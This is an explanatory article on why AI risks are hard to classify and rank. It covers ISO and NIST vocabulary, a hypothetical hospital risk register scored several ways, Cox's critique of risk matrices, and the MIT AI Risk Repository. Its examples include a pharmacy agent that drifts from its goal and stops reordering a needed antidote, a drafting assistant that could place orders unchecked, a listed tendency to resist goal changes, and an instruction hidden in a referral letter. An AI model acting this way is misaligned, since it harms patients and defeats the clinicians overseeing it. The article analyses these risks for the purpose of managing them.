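# Why AI Risks Are Hard to Classify and Prioritise

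## What it means to classify and rank an AI risk

AI risk management means finding the harms an AI system could cause, judging how likely and severe each one is, and deciding what to do about them. Companies that train AI models do this, as do the hospitals, law firms and public agencies that use the models. Many of the methods come from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where engineers usually know what a product is for and can estimate how often it fails.

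Classifying an AI risk means deciding what kind of risk it is, which determines who deals with it, under which rules and with what tools. Ranking risks means deciding which to address first, and therefore where limited time and money go. Both are harder for AI than for most products, partly because the basic terms have more than one meaning.

### The parts of a risk

Suppose a parent asks the chatbot on a hospital's website how much painkiller to give a small child, and it answers with a dose ten times too high. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a vocabulary for describing such cases, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. The table uses that vocabulary, except for "severity" and the definition of risk, which come from safety engineering.

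| Term | Meaning | The chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination | The model can produce a false number as fluently as a true one, and no software checks the number against a dosing table |
| Event | An occurrence or a change in circumstances | The chatbot gives the wrong dose and the parent follows it |
| Consequence | The outcome of the event | The overdose damages the child's liver |
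| Likelihood | The chance that something happens | One dosing question in 100,000 ends this way |
| Severity | How bad the consequence is | Anything from a night in hospital to death |
| Risk | A possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be | A rare but possibly fatal overdose |

The likelihood figure is invented to show how such an estimate works. Suppose that one dosing answer in 10,000 is badly wrong and that one parent in ten acts on a wrong answer without checking it. The chance of an overdose is then 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 questions. If parents ask two million such questions a year, about 20 children a year receive an overdose. "One in 100,000" and "20 a year" describe the same risk, but people would probably react to them differently. ISO also accepts likelihoods expressed in words such as "rare", and people are even more likely to mean different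 things by those.

ISO defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Safety standards define it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the safety definition for the most capable AI systems, because they see protecting human life as the main aim there. The choice of definition affects what counts as reducing risk. If the hospital insures itself against lawsuits over wrong doses, it reduces a risk to its own objectives, but the child is in as much danger as before.

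Writers also disagree about how to distinguish a risk from its source. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) mentions an alternative usage in which a risk is a possible unwanted event and a risk source is its underlying, structural cause. In the hospital, the software team might record the dosing problem as "hallucination" (the source), the legal department as "wrong medical advice" (the event) and the doctors as "patient harm" (the consequence). An organisation that counts these as three risks, rather than as parts of one causal chain, will rank them separately and may well give them different scores.

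### The steps of risk management

ISO's general guidelines, ISO 31000, apply to any organisation and any type of risk. The British edition, BSI's *Risk management* (2018), describes a process with these main steps, applied here to the hospital:

1. Set the scope, context and criteria. The hospital decides which uses of the chatbot to examine, how it will measure risk and how much it will accept.
2. Identify the risks. Staff look for sources, events and consequences, including sources that the hospital does not control, such as the model itself.
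3. Analyse them. Staff estimate likelihood and severity and check how well the existing safeguards work.
4. Evaluate them. The hospital compares the results with its criteria. It may then do nothing more, consider treatment, study the risk further, keep its present safeguards or reconsider whether it wants a medical chatbot.
5. Treat the risks that need it.
6. Monitor and review the results.

Treating a risk includes more than adding safeguards. The hospital could avoid the risk by blocking dosing questions, or remove its source by making the chatbot quote a dosing table instead of generating a number. Requiring a pharmacist's approval would make an overdose less likely, and showing an emergency phone number beside every answer might limit the harm. The hospital could also share the financial loss through insurance, or knowingly accept the risk.

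Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. According to the ISO vocabulary, it can include risks nobody has identified, which is a serious concern for AI because developers do not always know what a new model can do. Treatment can also create new risks. For example, a parent who gets no answer from the hospital's chatbot may ask another one that has no safeguards.

Organisations commonly keep the results in a risk register, a written list with a score, an owner and a treatment for each risk. Many score the risks with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) is guidance only, and organisations cannot be certified for following it. A committee draft of its third edition is under review.

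### The lifecycle of an AI system

The process is iterative in practice, as BSI notes, although it looks like a sequence. For AI, the repetition follows the system's lifecycle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages. Developers collect and clean data. They pre-train a model on those data for weeks or months, which gives it general abilities, and then post-train it, for example by rewarding the outputs they want, with rounds of testing in between. They integrate the model into a system by adding features such as a chat window, filters and web access. They deploy the system, either inside the company or to outside users, and then monitor and update it. The lifecycle ends with retirement, when the developer withdraws the model.

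A wrong dose can come from almost any of these stages. The training data may include outdated leaflets. Post-training may have rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance. The people who built the website may not have connected the dosing table. The developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use (here the hospital), are often different organisations. If the developer updates the model in March, the risk assessment that the hospital finished in February no longer describes the product in use, even though the hospital has changed nothing.

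*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check or update the most important risk management steps whenever they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. This is sensible for developers, but a deployer has less control over the timing because it usually doesn't decide when the model changes.

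### General-purpose models, and what a model can do, tends to do and has access to

A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, including some that its developer did not specifically train it to do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so it can stop being a frontier model without changing if a competitor releases a better one. Researchers use these terms loosely. Barrett and colleagues group "general-purpose", "foundation", "generative" and "frontier" models under one umbrella term, and Ziosi and colleagues apply "frontier AI" to general-purpose systems broadly. The distinction between a model and a system is firmer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

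The first step of risk management is for an organisation to say what its product is for, which is hard with a general-purpose model. A dosing calculator has one intended use, but a parent can ask a general chatbot about painkillers even if its developer only had office work in mind. Ziosi and colleagues argue that sorting AI systems into categories can speed up this step but depends on good categories, and that general-purpose systems do not fit easily into any one of them. A company may also describe its system in whatever way puts it in the category with the lightest duties.

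When people call a model dangerous, they often conflate its capability, propensity and access. Capability is what the model can do, while propensity is what it tends to do. Access, technically called "affordance", is what the model's surroundings allow it to reach, such as tools, computing power or physical equipment. Much of this access comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

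The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, uses this division in its list of possible risk sources. It lists skill in cyberattacks and long-range planning as capabilities, and tendencies to hallucinate and to resist changes to a goal as propensities. The ability to use tools is also a capability, while access to tools is an affordance. In the hospital, the chatbot's ability to calculate a dose from a child's weight is a capability, and its tendency to guess when the weight is missing is a propensity. If the hospital then connects the chatbot to its prescribing software, the same guess can become an order for medicine with no parent or nurse in between. A test of the model alone would miss this much larger risk, because the model itself has not changed.

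### Five named risks that differ in kind

Bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a system treats people. For example, a model that scores job applications might give the same CV a lower score when the name on it is a woman's. People can detect this bias only by comparing many of the model's outputs.

Privacy loss is the exposure or misuse of personal information. A single chatbot output can cause it, for example by repeating a private person's phone number from the training data. The harm can also occur before the model produces any output, as when a developer gathers patients' medical records without permission.

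A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, like the invented dose. It is a property of an output, and anyone with a reliable source can check for it.

Overreliance means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability or role warrants. For example, a nurse might stop looking up doses because a chatbot has been right for six months. The problem is the nurse's habit, and it exists even while every answer is correct. Better accuracy may make it worse, since people have little reason to keep checking a system that rarely fails.

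Goal drift occurs when an AI agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. An agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep the pharmacy stocked within a budget. Over several weeks, the agent comes to treat the budget as the whole task and stops reordering an antidote that doctors need twice a year. Each order looks reasonable by itself and the fault is in the agent's conduct over time, so checking individual outputs will probably not catch it.

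These differences make a single list awkward. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists bias as a propensity, and so as a source of risk, but it also lists "non-discrimination" among the things at risk. Its risk sources have no separate entry for overreliance; the nearest is "inappropriate use of the model". The categories also overlap in real cases. If a nurse gives a wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it, both "hallucination" and "overreliance" are fair descriptions. The first would require the developer to work on the model and the second would require the hospital to retrain its staff, so each has some reason to prefer the label that leaves the work to the other.

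Even deciding which risks to list requires judgement. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They leave bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to other assessments, without claiming that those problems have gone away.

### Putting risks in order

Older industries often rank risks, and decide which to accept, by how often harm is likely to occur. Ziosi and colleagues cite the rule in American aviation that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can compare designs against that number. Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. These thresholds are easier to test than rates of harm, but they measure risk only indirectly. They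 leave out much of what determines whether harm occurs, such as who wants to misuse the model. They also suit some risks badly, such as violations of people's rights, which tests of ability can't detect.

The ranking also depends on the point of comparison. The hospital can rank its risks as they stood before any safeguards, or by the residual risk that remains with safeguards in place. It can also consider marginal risk, which is the risk the chatbot adds to what parents would face anyway, for instance if they searched the web for a dose. This comparison is fair because parents would still look for answers without the chatbot. But the baseline can change. If a developer compares each new model only with its previous one, every increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing, as Ziosi and colleagues also point out.

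Some risks have no usable number. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers track important risks even when nobody can yet measure them, and the advice applies equally to deployers. The hospital can enter "nurses lose the habit of checking doses" in its register and leave the likelihood blank. Someone still has to decide whether to rank that entry above or below the risks that have scores.

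## A hospital's risk register and how its order changes with the method

A risk without a score is hard to place in a register, but scored risks can also change places depending on how an organisation combines the numbers. The following example is invented, including all its scores and sums of money. A British hospital buys an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines to continue and which test results are still outstanding. The assistant is an agent that searches the patient's record, writes a draft and keeps notes on doctors' corrections. A doctor then edits and signs the draft.

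### Building the register

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a voluntary method for managing AI risks. It is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector, and a British hospital can use it as well as an American one. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Once governance is in place, an organisation can take the other three in any order, though NIST expects most users to begin with map.

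Under govern, the hospital assigns an owner to each entry in the register. For some entries, the natural owner works for another company. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the framework for general-purpose models, advise each organisation to take on the tasks for which it has better information or more ability to act than others in the supply chain. By that principle, the developer would work on the model's tendency to invent facts, and the hospital on its doctors' habits. This arrangement depends on the two sharing what they know. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the framework about measuring and ranking risks, warns that a developer may use different risk metrics from the deployer and may not disclose them.

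Under map, the hospital describes how it will use the assistant, lists what could go wrong and makes a first estimate of their likelihood and magnitude. The framework's suggested evidence includes past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of people outside the team. This evidence is much easier to find for invented facts than for goal drift, so the first estimate for goal drift is close to a guess.

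Under the measure function, the hospital tests the assistant, starting with the most significant risks, and records which risks it will not or cannot measure. This is somewhat circular, because the hospital has to know which risks are significant before it has measured them. In practice, it needs to rank the risks roughly before testing and improve the ranking afterwards.

Under the framework's manage function, the hospital decides whether to go ahead and then which risks to treat. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces the wording, which bases treatment priority on "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The hospital also needs a way to switch off the assistant if it behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and a procedure for risks nobody had listed.

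### NIST's 12 generative AI risks

The hospital can start the mapping step from an existing list. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The table compares the hospital's five entries with these 12 risks.

| Hospital's entry | NIST's category | How well they match |
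|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Confabulation | Closely. One of NIST's examples is a false summary of patient information that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis |
| Overreliance | Human-AI configuration | Partly. The category also covers unjustified distrust of AI, treating it as human and emotional entanglement with it |
| Bias | Harmful bias or homogenization | Closely, though the category also covers outputs that are too uniform |
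| Privacy loss | Data privacy | Closely. The category includes correct guesses about things a person never disclosed |
| Goal drift | None | NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems |

The other eight categories are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; environmental impacts; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (badly vetted data, models or software from suppliers). Several of these have little to do with discharge summaries. The example also leaves out information security and the value chain to stay short, but a real hospital should keep at least those two, since an attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter that the assistant reads.

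NIST names some of its risks after an outcome, some after the thing at risk and some after a source, so a register copied from the list will mix all three. Its optional grouping of the 12 risks is not much more consistent. Data privacy appears in all three groups (technical risks, misuse by humans and harm to society). Human-AI configuration appears under misuse, which puts a tired doctor who signs an unread draft in the same group as someone seeking help with a weapon. The omission of goal drift matters more, because if the hospital copies the list and adds nothing, goal drift gets no score under any method.

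NIST had not replaced either document by October 2026. It is revising the framework, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's home page, which still offers the Generative AI Profile of July 2024. In April 2026 it also released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last changed on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework and the note. (The page's title follows the Trump administration, which now refers to AI as "super intelligence", as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

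The revision could change which risks the framework mentions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction concerns the framework, but if NIST applies it to the Profile too, the categories for information integrity and environmental impacts are obvious candidates for rewriting. Hospitals that take their categories from NIST would then start from a different list, even though the technology had not changed.

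### What NIST advises about ranking

NIST says the highest risks in a given context of use need the most urgent attention, but it offers no formula for ranking them and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to bear. It also argues that trying to eliminate every risk can be counterproductive, because this wastes scarce resources and makes triage impractical. Systems whose outputs affect people may deserve higher priority from the start, and a discharge assistant would be one of them.

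One of NIST's recommendations overrides any ranking. If severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Barrett and colleagues build on this by asking developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Before it sees any scores, a hospital could likewise decide what would make it withdraw the assistant.

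NIST also warns that measurements taken early in the lifecycle may differ from later ones. Some risks are latent at first and grow as the system and its use change, and laboratory results may not match those in real settings. Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 200 old records before buying it. The doctors know it is a test, so they read every line and find a number of invented medicines. The test cannot detect overreliance, because nobody has had time to develop the habit of signing without reading. A ranking based on this test would put hallucination far ahead of overreliance, mainly because hallucination was the risk the test could detect. NIST cautions more generally that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low.

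### Severity times likelihood

The hospital's risk committee begins with the usual risk matrix. It scores each risk's severity from 1 (no harm) to 5 (several deaths) and its likelihood from 1 (once in 20 years or less often) to 5 (every week), with 3 meaning every few years. It then multiplies the two scores.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A draft lists a medicine that the patient never took | 3 | 5 | 15 |
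| Overreliance | Doctors sign drafts without reading them, and a serious error gets through | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Bias | Drafts leave out more symptoms for patients who needed an interpreter, and one of them misses treatment | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Privacy loss | A draft discloses another patient's diagnosis | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Goal drift | Doctors correct short drafts less often, so the assistant comes to aim for brevity and omits outstanding test results | 5 | 1 | 5 |

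Hallucination ranks first and goal drift last. The committee could defend this order, since invented facts turn up every week and its members have never seen the assistant's goals drift.

These scores do not show how much risk the assistant adds, because junior doctors also omit test results when they write summaries by hand. NIST says a human baseline is difficult to set systematically because AI performs tasks differently from people. For example, an assistant might omit fewer test results than a junior doctor but invent more medicines.

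### Adding the difficulty of detection

Engineers often use a third score. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military developed in the 1940s and manufacturers later adopted, a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail. The team scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, then multiplies the three scores. Manufacturers have traditionally scored each factor out of 10, but the hospital keeps its five-point scale, where 5 means hardest to detect.

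The committee gives hallucination a 2, because a doctor with the record open can spot a medicine that the patient never took. Privacy loss gets a 3. Bias and goal drift each get a 4, because neither is likely to show in a single draft. Overreliance gets a 5, because a signature looks the same whether or not the doctor has read the letter.

The new scores are 60 for overreliance (12 × 5), 48 for bias (12 × 4), 30 for hallucination (15 × 2), 24 for privacy loss (8 × 3) and 20 for goal drift (5 × 4). Overreliance now leads, and hallucination falls from first to third.

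Scoring detection is reasonable, because an error that somebody catches in time does no harm. But hallucination's low detection score is valid only if doctors check the drafts, and overreliance means that they have stopped checking. NIST likewise notes that excessive deference to automated systems can worsen the risks from confabulation and bias. If the doctors stop checking, hallucination's detection score should rise from 2 to 5, which would bring its total to 75 and return it to the top of the ranking. The method treats overreliance and hallucination as separate failures, although overreliance largely determines how dangerous hallucination is.

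Multiplication can also push trivial problems up the list. Suppose the assistant regularly misspells the name of a ward. This harms nobody (1), happens every week (5) and nearly always escapes notice (5), so it scores 25, more than goal drift's 20. A hospital that uses this method therefore needs a separate rule for severe outcomes.

### Expected yearly loss

The hospital's board has to weigh the assistant against other kinds of risk, such as a leaking roof or a shortage of nurses, and a score of 60 does not help it do that. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST published in October 2026, discusses using registers of technology risks as input to an organisation's overall risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft expresses technology risks, including those from AI, in financial,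 mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. The comment period runs until 7 December 2026.

The simplest financial method multiplies the cost of an event by how often it happens in a year. If overreliance lets ten serious errors through each year, and each costs the hospital £40,000, the expected annual loss is £400,000. The committee's other estimates are £300,000 for hallucination, £200,000 for privacy loss and £150,000 for bias.

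Bias has dropped below privacy loss, probably because the calculation counts the hospital's losses, and patients bear most of the harm from bias. A regulator can fine the hospital for a leaked diagnosis, but a patient who received a less detailed summary may never find out and so never sue. Adding a measure of the hospital's mission, such as the number of patients harmed, would correct some of this, but the board would then have to decide how many pounds equal one harmed patient.

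Goal drift is the hardest risk to cost. The committee thinks a bad case, in which thousands of patients miss follow-up treatment before anyone notices, would cost £50 million. Its members' guesses for the yearly probability run from 0.01% to 5%, so the expected loss is between £5,000 and £2.5 million a year. Goal drift could therefore be the smallest item on the list or by far the largest.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
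|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity × likelihood | Hallucination | Overreliance (tied) | Bias (tied) | Privacy loss | Goal drift |
| Severity × likelihood × detection | Overreliance | Bias | Hallucination | Privacy loss | Goal drift |
| Yearly loss, goal drift at 0.01% | Overreliance | Hallucination | Privacy loss | Bias | Goal drift |
| Yearly loss, goal drift at 5% | Goal drift | Overreliance | Hallucination | Privacy loss | Bias |

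Most of the movement happens within half a percentage point of that range, where goal drift rises from last place to first. It overtakes bias when its yearly probability passes 0.3% (£150,000 ÷ £50 million), then privacy loss at 0.4%, hallucination at 0.6% and overreliance at 0.8%.

Experience will not settle the question soon. As a statistical rule of thumb, after n years without an event, one can be about 95% confident that its yearly probability is below 3/n. To show that the probability is under 0.8%, the hospital would need about 375 years without an incident. It could instead pool one year of records with 375 other hospitals, but only if their assistants fail independently. Assistants that use the same model may fail together, a danger NIST discusses as "algorithmic monoculture". Every major update also changes the system, which makes records from earlier years weaker evidence.

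### When an update gives the assistant more access

Six months later, the supplier releases an update that lets the assistant order tests and medicines without a doctor's signature. The committee raises the likelihood of goal drift from 1 to 3, which raises its score from 5 to 15, level with hallucination. The score that includes detection rises from 20 to 60, level with overreliance.

Even goal drift's score of 4 for difficulty of detection may now be too low. MeriTalk reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A doctor may have an hour to notice a bad draft, but a pharmacy can dispense a wrongly ordered medicine in minutes. If the committee raises the score to 5, goal drift's total becomes 75 and it ranks first alone.

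The score of 15 seems inconsistent with the financial estimate. On the committee's scale, a likelihood of 3 means every few years. A £50 million loss every five years would cost £10 million a year, almost ten times as much as the other four risks together. No hospital would switch on a feature that it expected to cause such losses, yet the matrix ranks the risk equal with invented medicines in draft letters.

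The committee has probably scored two different events, taking the severity from the worst case and the likelihood from a much milder one, such as an assistant that gradually starts ordering unnecessary scans. If it split the entry in two, unnecessary scans might score 2 × 3 = 6, and the worst case 5 × 1 = 5 or perhaps 5 × 2 = 10. Neither entry would then be near the top, so the order also depends on how a committee divides its entries.

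### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that some of these problems come from the grid itself and would remain even if every estimate were correct. He treated the matrix as a simplified picture of probability multiplied by loss, and asked what conditions it must meet to represent that quantity properly. One modest requirement is that every risk in a red cell (top priority) should be larger than every risk in a green cell (lowest priority).

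Even this is difficult to satisfy. In a grid with probability bands 20 percentage points wide and loss bands £200,000 wide, two neighbouring cells cover losses from £400,000 to £600,000, one for probabilities up to 20% and the other for 20% to 40%. A risk with a 19% probability and a £590,000 loss falls in the first cell and has an expected loss of £112,100. A risk with a 21% probability and a £410,000 loss falls in the second and has an expected loss of £86,100. If the first cell were green and the second red, the green risk would be larger than the red one. The same argument applies to any two cells that share an edge, so a red cell can never border a green one.

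A second result is that no cell in the column for the lowest likelihoods can properly be red. The column extends down to a probability of zero, so every cell in it includes risks with an expected loss close to zero, however high the severity, and those risks are smaller than some in the green cells. The hospital originally put goal drift in this column, in a cell that covers both the £5,000 estimate and the £2.5 million one, and no single colour suits both.

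Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%. They perform worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and he showed that they can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The hospital's register has this pattern, with severity rising from 3 to 5, and never dropping, as likelihood falls from 5 to 1. The committee should therefore trust its ranking less than it would with any other pattern, though this does not prove that the ranking is worse than random.

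Multiplying the scores is also a problem because the numbers 1 to 5 only indicate order, so a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Suppose the committee decides that each step is roughly three times as bad as the one before and relabels the severities 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Goal drift then scores 100, bias 90, privacy loss 60, hallucination 50 and overreliance 40. This is nearly the reverse of the original order, even though the committee has not changed its view of which outcomes are worse or more frequent.

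### The case for keeping them

Defenders of risk matrices can accept the mathematics and still object that organisations lack the information the alternatives need. An expected loss of £400,000 looks more precise than a matrix score of 12, but the hospital guessed both the ten errors and the £40,000. A board may trust the figure more than it should because it is in pounds, whereas a matrix at least looks rough.

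A nurse, a lawyer and a software engineer can also fill in a matrix together in an afternoon. When the nurse gives overreliance a 5 and the engineer gives it a 2, they have to explain their scores, and this may be more useful than the final score. A matrix uses likelihood and severity, which researchers also asked 272 experts to judge for 24 AI risks, according to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Peter Slattery, one of those researchers, says in the same article that many organisations still treat AI risk as a compliance matter or a distant concern. A crude matrix would be an improvement for them. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind the scores, and did not call for a ban.

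These are good reasons to use a matrix for a first sorting, especially of risks that an organisation has seen often enough to score with some confidence. They are weaker when the matrix is used to rank goal drift, because they depend on the errors being small and on discussion correcting them. The hospital's estimates for goal drift differ by a factor of 500, and its staff have no experience of the problem to discuss. The hospital would do better to leave such risks out of the multiplication and apply a rule like NIST's, under which the prospect of a catastrophe calls for a decision about whether to deploy at all.

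### Ranking treatments instead of risks

Money spent on the largest risk does not always prevent the most loss, which is another of Cox's objections to allocating a budget by matrix category. The framework allows for this by referring to "available resources or methods". Suppose the hospital could buy software that compares every medicine in a draft with the prescribing record. It costs £50,000 a year and prevents half of the £300,000 loss from hallucination, so each pound spent prevents £3 of loss. Giving doctors protected time to read drafts would cost £300,000 and prevent three quarters of the £400,000 loss from overreliance, so each pound prevents £1 of loss. On these figures the hospital should buy the software first, even though overreliance causes the larger loss.

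The same approach makes goal drift easier to handle. The hospital can leave order entry switched off. If the feature would save £100,000 of staff time a year, leaving it off is worth the lost savings when the feature would add more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of the £50 million loss (£100,000 ÷ £50 million). The committee cannot measure that increase either, but judging whether it is above or below 0.2 percentage points is easier than choosing a probability between 0.01% and 5%.

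## The MIT repository and the experts who ranked its 24 risks

The hospital wrote its own list of five risks, and one of them fit none of NIST's 12 categories. Dozens of other organisations and researchers have published lists, which differ in the risks they include and the names they use. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that combines these lists. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it, and several of them later ran the survey in which 272 experts judged its 24 categories of risk.

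### How 74 lists became one

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which people use the same name for different risks and also give a single risk several names. A "privacy" risk can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government surveils people. A hospital and a civil liberties group could both rank privacy first while worrying about different things.

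To build a common list, the researchers looked for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They collected 17,288 records, too many to read, so they used software that learns from reviewers' decisions and shows them the most promising records first. The software put one paper that the team already considered essential several thousand places down the queue, until a switch to a different model brought it to the top. Forty-three documents qualified, and later recommendations added another 31 by December 2025. Of these 74 documents, 27 never define the kind of AI they discuss.

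The team copied every category and subcategory of risk in its original wording, which produced 1,725 entries. This total is larger than the number of distinct dangers because many documents describe the same problem, and categories and their subcategories are counted separately. For example, a document that lists the leaking of sensitive information under "privacy risks" adds two entries.

The researchers sorted the entries by starting with six areas of risk that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had proposed for language models in 2022, then changing the scheme wherever entries did not fit. The six areas had no good place for failures of AI systems themselves, security attacks on those systems, competition between developers, or weak governance, so the researchers added categories for them. The final scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains and covers 1,506 of the entries (87%). The others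 were too vague or did not meet the researchers' definition of a risk.

The last column of the table comes from the previous edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which covered 1,612 entries from 65 documents.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents covering the domain (previous edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
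| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of consensus reality | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
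| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

In the current edition, the average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains and the most complete covers 20. An organisation that copies its categories from a single published list will therefore probably miss most of what other authors consider a risk. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in only 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%.

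### Why the repository has a second classification

Some of the 74 documents sort risks by the harm that results, such as discrimination. Others sort them by how they arise, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". That category could include a biased hiring tool, a leak of medical records or a system that helps someone build a weapon, so it doesn't fit in any single domain. The researchers concluded that one scheme could not cover both kinds of category, so they built a second one for causes. They adapted it from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways an AI system might become dangerous.

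The causal scheme records who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. In the current edition, 1,480 entries contained enough information to be classified this way.

| Question | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | An AI system 42%; people 38%; both together, or unclear 21% |
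| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%; no 35%; unclear about 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62%; both, or unclear 25% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of painkiller, the obvious classification is a risk caused by an AI system, unintentionally and after deployment. But someone who blames the developer for training the model on outdated leaflets would describe a human cause, before deployment. The reviewers followed each source's wording and did not judge the true cause themselves, so both descriptions could enter the database in different classes.

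The percentages therefore measure how authors write about risks, and are little help in working out where harm comes from. The 13% for risks before deployment does not mean that development is safe. Slattery and colleagues similarly warn that too much attention to deployed systems may cause people to miss threats from development itself. They also suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks that people cause and technical standards for those that AI systems cause. That works for an individual risk, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much effort each approach deserves, because far more authors may mention a minor problem than a serious one.

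### Where the five named risks belong

Each of the five risks fits naturally in one place in the repository, but a reasonable person might put it in a second.

| Risk | Closest subdomain | Documents covering that subdomain (previous edition) | Another possible place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy loss | Compromise of privacy | 59% | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
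| Hallucination | False or misleading information | 37% | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Overreliance | Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Goal drift | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | Lack of capability or robustness |

Different examples of bias belong in different subdomains. A lower score for a woman's CV is discrimination, while discharge summaries that omit more symptoms for patients who needed an interpreter are closer to unequal performance. Overreliance, by contrast, shares a subdomain with emotional dependence and treating an AI system as a person. A nurse who stops checking doses and a teenager who falls in love with a chatbot are therefore in the same category, although almost nothing that helps one would help the other.

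Goal drift fits here, but awkwardly. The phrase "its own goals" implies that the hospital's pharmacy agent had acquired an aim that competed with its instructions. The agent may instead have lost track of half of those instructions over several weeks, which looks more like a lack of robustness. The label affects the remedy, because people who suspect a competing goal will want to know how training produced it, while those who suspect a lapse may settle for better memory and regular reminders of the task.

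Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, and give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which fits both "misinformation" and "malicious actors". They still put each entry in the single most relevant category. One reviewer usually chose the category, consulting the team where necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. I would therefore not read much into small differences between category counts, and the same caution applies to any organisation that counts its own risks this way.

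The team also excluded classifications that cover only one sector, and it advises people in narrow fields such as medical diagnostics to consult those as well.

### Weapons and dangerous capabilities

The overlap between "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" matters most for the ranking, because the experts placed both at or near the top. The weapons category covers people who use AI to write malware, design a pathogen or operate autonomous weapons. The capabilities category covers the abilities themselves, such as deception or skill in cyberattacks, which could cause harm through misuse, accidents or a model acting against its users' aims. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both categories.

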